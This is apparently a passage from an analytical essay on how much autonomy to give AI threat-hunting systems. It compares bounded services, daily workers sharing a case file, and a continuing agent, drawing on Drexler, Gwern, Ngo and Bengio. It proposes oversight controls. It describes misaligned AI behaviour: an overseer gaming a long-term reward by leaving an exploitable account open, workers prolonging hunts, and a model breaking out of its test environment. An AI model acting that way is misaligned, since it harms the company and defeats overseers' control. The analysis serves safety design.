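| Bromiley | 7% of those using AI call their deployment fully autonomous |

The survey results differ partly because the questions were different. Kai's survey is about finding and repairing known weaknesses, where a mistaken fix may break a program but doesn't lead to anyone being accused. Torq also found that only 3% of its respondents want a person to approve everything, and that 72% are comfortable with autonomous AI on problems of medium severity or below. That can be true even if most of Darktrace's respondents still require approval, since people may be comfortable with something their employer forbids. Every percentage in the news reports of Flashpoint's survey is a multiple of five, which suggests either rounding or a very small sample.

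In Darktrace's survey, 18% of security chiefs but only 9% of threat analysts said their AI could act independently. The analysts work more closely with the tools, so their answers are probably more accurate.

None of these figures measures how much freedom organisations give automated hunters. The closest evidence comes from Bromiley, who asked which decisions people would trust AI to make without human involvement. Almost half chose classifying threats, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real and 29% chose spotting abnormal behaviour, the two tasks that make up most of a hunter's work.

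### The argument from speed

The main argument for more autonomy is that attackers are fast. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues that autonomous AI lets defenders find and fix threats at machine speed. Strike48 adds that attackers are already using agents, while most defenders are not. The fastest intrusions support the case for autonomy. Kutscher gives a figure of 22 seconds for one group to hand a victim over to another, which leaves no time to contact anyone. In the Trellix survey, detection and response took 15 hours on average.

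Palmer quotes one of Flashpoint's respondents as saying, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." This is true for the payroll account but not for the sales laptop, because the costs in the formula differ.

Speed is also a weaker reason to remove human approval in hunting than in defence generally. If the company hunts once a month, an intruder who has just been discovered may have been there for weeks, and a hunt can take an hour or more, so another 20 minutes for a person to read the evidence will rarely change the outcome. Automatic detection should handle the fastest attacks anyway. Before removing the approval step, the company should measure how much of its own delay comes from waiting for approval. If most of the 15 hours passes before anyone notices the intruder, faster approval won't help much.

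The company can give the hunter more freedom as evidence accumulates. At first the hunter would only propose actions, and people would record whether each was right. If it proposed disconnecting a laptop 100 times and was right every time, the company could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 3%. At $500 a mistake, a 3% error rate would cost an average of $15 per action, and the company could reasonably stop requiring approval. With the same record, disabling the payroll account could still cost an average of $6,000 per action, so a person should keep approving each one.

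## Whether hunting needs a system that pursues a goal

A company that gives its automated hunter a budget, an end date and a limited memory is assuming that hunting doesn't take a system that goes on pursuing a goal. There is an argument that it does:

1. A hidden intruder may be doing something that nobody has listed.
2. Finding that intruder means choosing each search in light of the last one.
3. The work has no natural end.
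4. Only a system with a lasting goal can choose searches that way and keep at it indefinitely.

If all four premises are true, bounded services can do the routine part of hunting, but a company that wants to catch inventive intruders needs an agent that never stops looking for them. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. The best-known arguments about it concern AI in general and apply to hunting only by analogy.

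### What the first three premises show

The first premise is true, but an unlisted method can still leave traces that a check for something else picks up. This happened at the State Department when intruders used a stolen Microsoft key. When no existing check picks up the traces, somebody has to think of a new hypothesis, and having a lasting goal does not guarantee that they will.

The second premise is also true, since a plan that fixes every search in advance soon needs billions of them. But a procedure can choose each search based on the last result and still be short-lived. Suppose the hunter finds a malicious program on the payroll server and wants to know when it arrived. The company has 500 nightly backups, and the hunter checks the middle one first. If the program is there, the hunter next checks the middle of the earlier half, and if not, the middle of the later half. Each check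 halves the possibilities, so nine are enough, whereas going through the backups in order could take 500. (The method can go wrong if the intruder removed the program for a while.) A few lines of code can do this and stop when they have the date.

The third premise is true of the hunting programme but not of a single hunt, which can end when another search is no longer worth doing. Similarly, a hospital never finishes treating patients, but it can keep going without any doctor staying on duty forever because it has records, a rota and people who decide to keep it open.

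So hunting needs something to guide the choice of searches for an hour or a day, and something to start the next hunt. The fourth premise adds that one system must do both. Its defenders have to show that hunts go worse when a company splits these two jobs.

### Whether services can replace an agent

Drexler's Oxford report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that the work of AI in general can be divided into bounded tasks. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform such a task, and treats agents as one kind of product among many. A service can use broad knowledge without having long-term plans. For example, a translation system might draw on chemistry, history and psychology, but only to translate the text it is given.

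In one example, Drexler discusses other researchers' suggestion that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He replies that nobody would develop a system to do cancer research as a single task. The work includes designing experiments, modelling cells, reviewing proposals and allocating money, and different systems could do each part while people oversee them. He describes engineering design in a similar way. One component proposes designs, others simulate and score them, the cycle repeats, and a shared library stores the results for later projects.

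A hunt is quite similar, with hypotheses in place of designs and a case file in place of the library. The main difference is that the components of a hunt get much poorer feedback than those of a design system. An engineer can simulate a bridge to see whether it stands up, but a hunter whose search returns nothing can't tell whether the search was good.

Drexler also expects efficiency to keep services safe. A developer who optimises a component for its task will remove whatever the task doesn't need, leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is less reassuring for hunting, because nobody knows in advance which searches the task needs. A sales employee's laptop would be a distraction for a service built to check scheduled tasks on servers, but training the service to avoid such distractions might also train it to miss the intruder.

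Drexler's larger aim is to show that the world could withstand hostile AI agents. AI systems would first simulate attacks and design defences, with the simulations tilted in the attackers' favour. Society would then deploy the best defences before dangerous agents appeared, give them far more resources than any attacker had, and keep watching for new threats. Drexler mostly discusses physical security and military strategy, but on hacking he notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security. Such a proof would not have helped the payroll administrator, because the intruder logged in with her real password.

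Networks are also a harder case, because his plan depends on preparing without opposition and intruders are already inside some networks. But the comparison shows why the fourth premise matters. Any such defence needs a way to find attackers nobody expected, and if only agents with lasting goals could do that, the defence would depend on the kind of system it is supposed to guard against.

### The case for agents

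The best-known argument against relying on tools is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It mainly argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build AI that works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern gives two reasons why agents would outcompete tools, neither of which concerns network security.

The first reason is economic. A person who approves each step limits how fast the process can go. If the person accounts for half the delay, no improvement in the machine can make the process more than twice as fast. In hunting, the person currently causes only a small part of the delay. If the machine takes 90 minutes to hunt and a person then spends 20 minutes reading the evidence, removing the review cuts the total time by only 18%. If a better model does the same hunt in nine minutes, the review takes up more than two-thirds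 of the total, and removing it makes the process over three times as fast. The company will then be under more pressure to drop the review.

The second reason is that a system that can choose its own actions learns more. A medical trial that reviews its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will improve faster if it can select more cat photos than if it has to train on whatever photos it is given. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent with enough experience to know when acting helps should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions.

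This is a strong argument for letting a hunter choose its own searches, but it doesn't show that the hunter needs a lasting goal. The medical trial adapts and then ends. A bounded service that picks 100 searches one at a time already has the advantage Gwern describes, and he would probably call it an agent. His proof also compares only the best that two systems could achieve, and leaves out the damage an agent might do while learning when not to act.

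His argument poses more of a problem for the limits on what a hunter may do. A hunter that could switch on new logging or plant a decoy account would probably find more intruders than one that can only read data, and it would find them sooner if it didn't have to ask first. So there may be more pressure to give a hunter more access than to let it run longer.

### Work that is hard to divide

Ngo (2019), who discussed the report with Drexler before writing *Comments on CAIS*, agrees that AI services will probably replace people in many difficult jobs before anyone builds a single system that outperforms people at nearly everything. He objects that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

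His example is writing the comments themselves. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing as he wrote, and he didn't see how separate services could share it. An experienced hunter may have a similar impression of a network. After three weeks, she may feel that the payroll server is "too quiet at night" without being able to point to a record that shows it. If she hands over to a colleague, the feeling probably won't be in her notes.

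This matters less if the impression leads to something that can be checked. Once someone has written down the suspicion that the server is quieter than others, a colleague can compare the number of events per night. The loss is greatest when the hunter doesn't know which details gave her the impression, because then she can't decide what to record.

Ngo also worries about the system that coordinates the services. It might have to work over very long periods to carry out and monitor complicated plans, which would make it much more like an agent. He guesses that Drexler would build this system out of bounded services too. If so, their disagreement is really about how well a divided system can compete.

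In a hunting programme, the overseer mainly decides what to hunt for next each month, and the company could judge it monthly by whether the hunts it chose found planted attacks. Judging it over longer periods would be riskier. If the company trained an overseer to maximise the number of real intruders found over five years, the overseer might learn to leave the former supplier's forgotten account open, because it attracts intruders who are easy to catch. The overseer would then be pursuing a lasting goal in a way that harms the company.

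A person could make the monthly decision instead. Drexler expects people to hand over decisions that need speed, such as guiding a missile, but to keep strategic ones, because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer excellent options. A monthly schedule leaves plenty of time to consider them. Ngo doubts that people will keep strategic decisions for long, since a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice adds nothing. The history of chess supports him. People and programs used to play well as teams, but Gwern reports that from around 2007 the human partner's mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while the company still has to decide whether its product designs matter more than its payroll, which a better hunter can't settle.

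### Forming hypotheses without a goal

A more recent proposal would separate thinking about intruders from pursuing them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories about what might have caused the data, and another answers questions with probabilities, averaging over all plausible theories instead of relying on one. It keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues discuss hacking mainly as something a dangerous AI might do, and hope to use their system for scientific research and for checking the actions of other AIs.

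Applied to the odd task on the payroll server, it might consider two theories, that the administrator forgot to put the task in the calendar (70%) and that someone stole her password (30%). These figures are invented, like those that follow. The company asks what each theory predicts about the computer that her account connected from. If she forgot, there is a 5% chance that it was someone else's computer, and if someone stole her password, an 80% chance. The two predictions are far apart, so the search is worth running. When it turns up the sales laptop, the chance of theft rises to 87%:

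0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.87

The system helped choose a search and interpret the result without pursuing the goal of catching anyone. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientists could design experiments in much the same way. Keeping both theories under consideration would also have protected a hunter tempted to accept the first innocent explanation.

The proposed system can weigh only the theories it has found, which limits its usefulness for hunting. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, because the searcher can never be sure of having found them all. They suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed. For a hunter, the equivalent is ATT&CK, which leaves out the methods that the first premise is about. An agent with a lasting goal has the same limitation.

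A more serious problem is that hunting is a loop. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers with other software, and feeding back the results. An automated hunt works in much the same way, because software gets the next search from the system, runs it and returns the result. Unless a person runs the loop, which is slow, the whole arrangement is an agent for as long as the hunt lasts. Bengio and colleagues do accept that a narrow agent might be safe enough if it has limited abilities and can take few actions, and a hunting system that can only read telemetry comes fairly close to that description.

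Older objections apply here too. Gwern would expect a system that only answers questions to lose to one that also gathers its own data. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that developers can't make an AI a docile tool just by wanting one, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. As evidence, it cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

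This objection applies mainly to hunters built from today's models. Bengio and colleagues share the concern about current training and want to train their system differently. But their design is a research plan, and they acknowledge that the methods it depends on had so far handled only short, specialised theories. A company that wants to hunt now has to use existing models, whose training may have given them unintended tendencies.

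### The same hunt run in three ways

To see what a lasting goal might add, imagine the company runs the same 30-day hunt for a stolen administrator account in three ways. Each version uses the same telemetry and language model and can make 3,000 searches.

- **A fixed list.** The model writes all 3,000 searches on the first day, and a program runs 100 a day.
- **Thirty workers.** Each morning the company starts a fresh copy of the model. It reads a shared case file, runs its searches, adds its findings and unfinished leads to the file, and ends at midnight.
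- **One continuing agent.** A single copy runs for the whole month and remembers what it has done.

All three will find a scheduled task that matches a search on the list. If that task leads to an account, then a laptop and then a second server, the list will find only the task. The agent can follow the trail, and so can the workers if each one writes down where the next should look. However, the handover leaves the workers fewer searches for hunting. If reading and checking the file uses ten searches a day, they have 2,700 left.

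The agent's clearest advantage is with faint clues. Suppose the intruder logs in four times during the month, each time for a few minutes and from a different computer. No single login is worth reporting, but any two together are suspicious. If the agent has a 90% chance of remembering each login, it will remember at least two more than 99% of the time. If each worker has only a 50% chance of writing down something so minor, the file will contain at least two of the logins 69% of the time.

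The company can narrow this gap by telling workers to list every unusual login in a table in the case file, however trivial. If that raises the chance of recording each one to 80%, the workers will have recorded at least two logins 97% of the time. The agent's 90% may also be too high. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for a month has to summarise its earlier work. Those summaries are in effect another case file, and they can also omit the faint clue.

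The workers have an advantage when someone makes an early mistake. Suppose that on the second day the hunter decides that the software-deployment accounts are harmless, but the intruder is using one of them. The fixed list may repeat the error for the rest of the month, and so may the agent, because all its later work builds on that judgement. If each of the 28 remaining workers has a 10% chance of questioning the second day's note and checking again, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. That figure assumes that the workers judge independently, but copies of one model reading the same note will tend to make the same mistake. The company could make their judgements more independent by using a different model every few days, or by showing some workers only the evidence.

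| What the intruder does | Fixed list | Thirty workers | Continuing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a task that a listed search would match | Found | Found | Found |
| Moves from a server to a laptop and a second server | Only the first trace | Found if the file passes on each lead | Found |
| Logs in briefly four times | Missed unless listed | 69%, or 97% with better notes | Over 99% |
| Uses an account that the hunter has wrongly cleared | Missed | Good chance if workers recheck | May be missed |
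| Switches to an unlisted method halfway through | Missed | Can adapt | Can adapt |

The comparison gives the fourth premise some support, because the agent does better when a clue seems too small to write down. It doesn't show that the agent does better overall, and the percentages are guesses. A company could measure them by planting the same attacks in three copies of its telemetry and running the hunt a different way on each. SherAgent's results are slight evidence that written records can work well, since it keeps its leads in a tree outside the model.

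### Whether the workers and the file are an agent

The strongest objection to this comparison is that the company has built a continuing agent without admitting it. The worker on day 12 follows a lead from day 11, and the worker on day 13 continues it. Someone who watched only the searches might not be able to tell the 30 workers from the single agent. If the workers and their file together form a system that pursues a goal for a month, their success can't show that hunting works without such a system.

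Gwern similarly thinks that Google Maps, taken as a whole, may count as an agent. Google designed it as a tool, but it directs many drivers, collects data on what they do and, he assumes, constantly tests changes that might increase its use. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into an agent, that an agent could also emerge by accident, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

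Whether the objection is right depends on what an agent is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. One test is what each system does if the company moves its login records to another table halfway through the hunt, so that searches of the old table find nothing. The fixed list keeps searching the old table, so it is not an agent. The continuing agent looks for the records elsewhere. So does whichever worker is on duty, and it writes the new table's name in the file for the others.

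By this definition, the workers and the case file together form an agent, and each worker is also an agent for a day. The objection is correct, so finding an inventive intruder probably does take something goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues' account of agency would lead to much the same conclusion. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness, and hold that a system needs some lasting state, which here is the case file, to keep track of its goal.

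But the objection doesn't make the fourth premise a reason to build an agent with a lasting goal of its own. People can read, correct or delete the file. If an entry for day 9 proposes searching the directors' email, a manager can cross it out before day 10. Drexler also points out that in a system with several agents, an outsider can deal with one member separately from the others. The company can ask a new worker to find the flaws in the previous day's report, and that worker has no earlier conclusion of its own to defend.

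The same test can reveal which goal the system has, such as finding an intruder or keeping the hunt going. The company could let workers request an extra week, and always grant these requests in some hunts and never in others. It would make sure that every hunt ended with no leads left. If workers learned from the file that requests were granted and then made more of them, with nothing left to investigate, the company would have evidence that the system was adapting in order to keep the hunt going.

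Such a tendency might come from the model rather than the file. Thirty copies of one model have had the same training, so if that training rewarded finding intruders, every copy may exaggerate weak evidence, and shutting one down each night won't change that. Dividing a hunt into days therefore limits the plans a system can carry forward, but not the tendencies each copy starts with. Hunts in which the company knows there is no intruder would reveal this one.

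### Who can end the hunt, widen it or grant access

Even if both arrangements are agents, the company may have more control over the workers than over the continuing agent. If nobody does anything, the workers stop at midnight, while the continuing agent runs until the end of the month. The company can end the workers' hunt early by not starting the next worker, but to end the agent's hunt early, somebody has to notice a reason and stop a running program. The difference is greatest when the people in charge are busy or the hunter's reports are misleading.

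The scope of the hunt is harder to protect. A worker might write "tomorrow, search everyone's email" in the case file, and the next worker might treat this as an order. After ten such entries, a hunt for stolen administrator accounts could become an investigation of the whole staff that no one at the company agreed to. To prevent this, the company should keep the instructions in a separate document that workers can read but not edit. The case file would then hold only evidence and suggestions, and a person would decide whether to change the instructions.

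Access should be separated in the same way. Each morning a separate program can give the new worker an account that can read only the approved records and expires that night. A worker could still pass on access that nobody had granted by copying a password into the case file, because people sometimes type passwords into commands and telemetry may record them. A program should therefore remove anything that looks like a password before the next worker reads the file.

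The company can also apply most of these controls to a continuing agent. It can give the agent instructions that the agent can't edit, an account that expires every night unless a person renews it, and notes that others can inspect. An agent under those controls may be safer than 30 workers without them. The workers would be especially risky if the program that starts them followed instructions in the case file, because each worker could then decide whether another one starts, what the new worker looks for and which records it can read.
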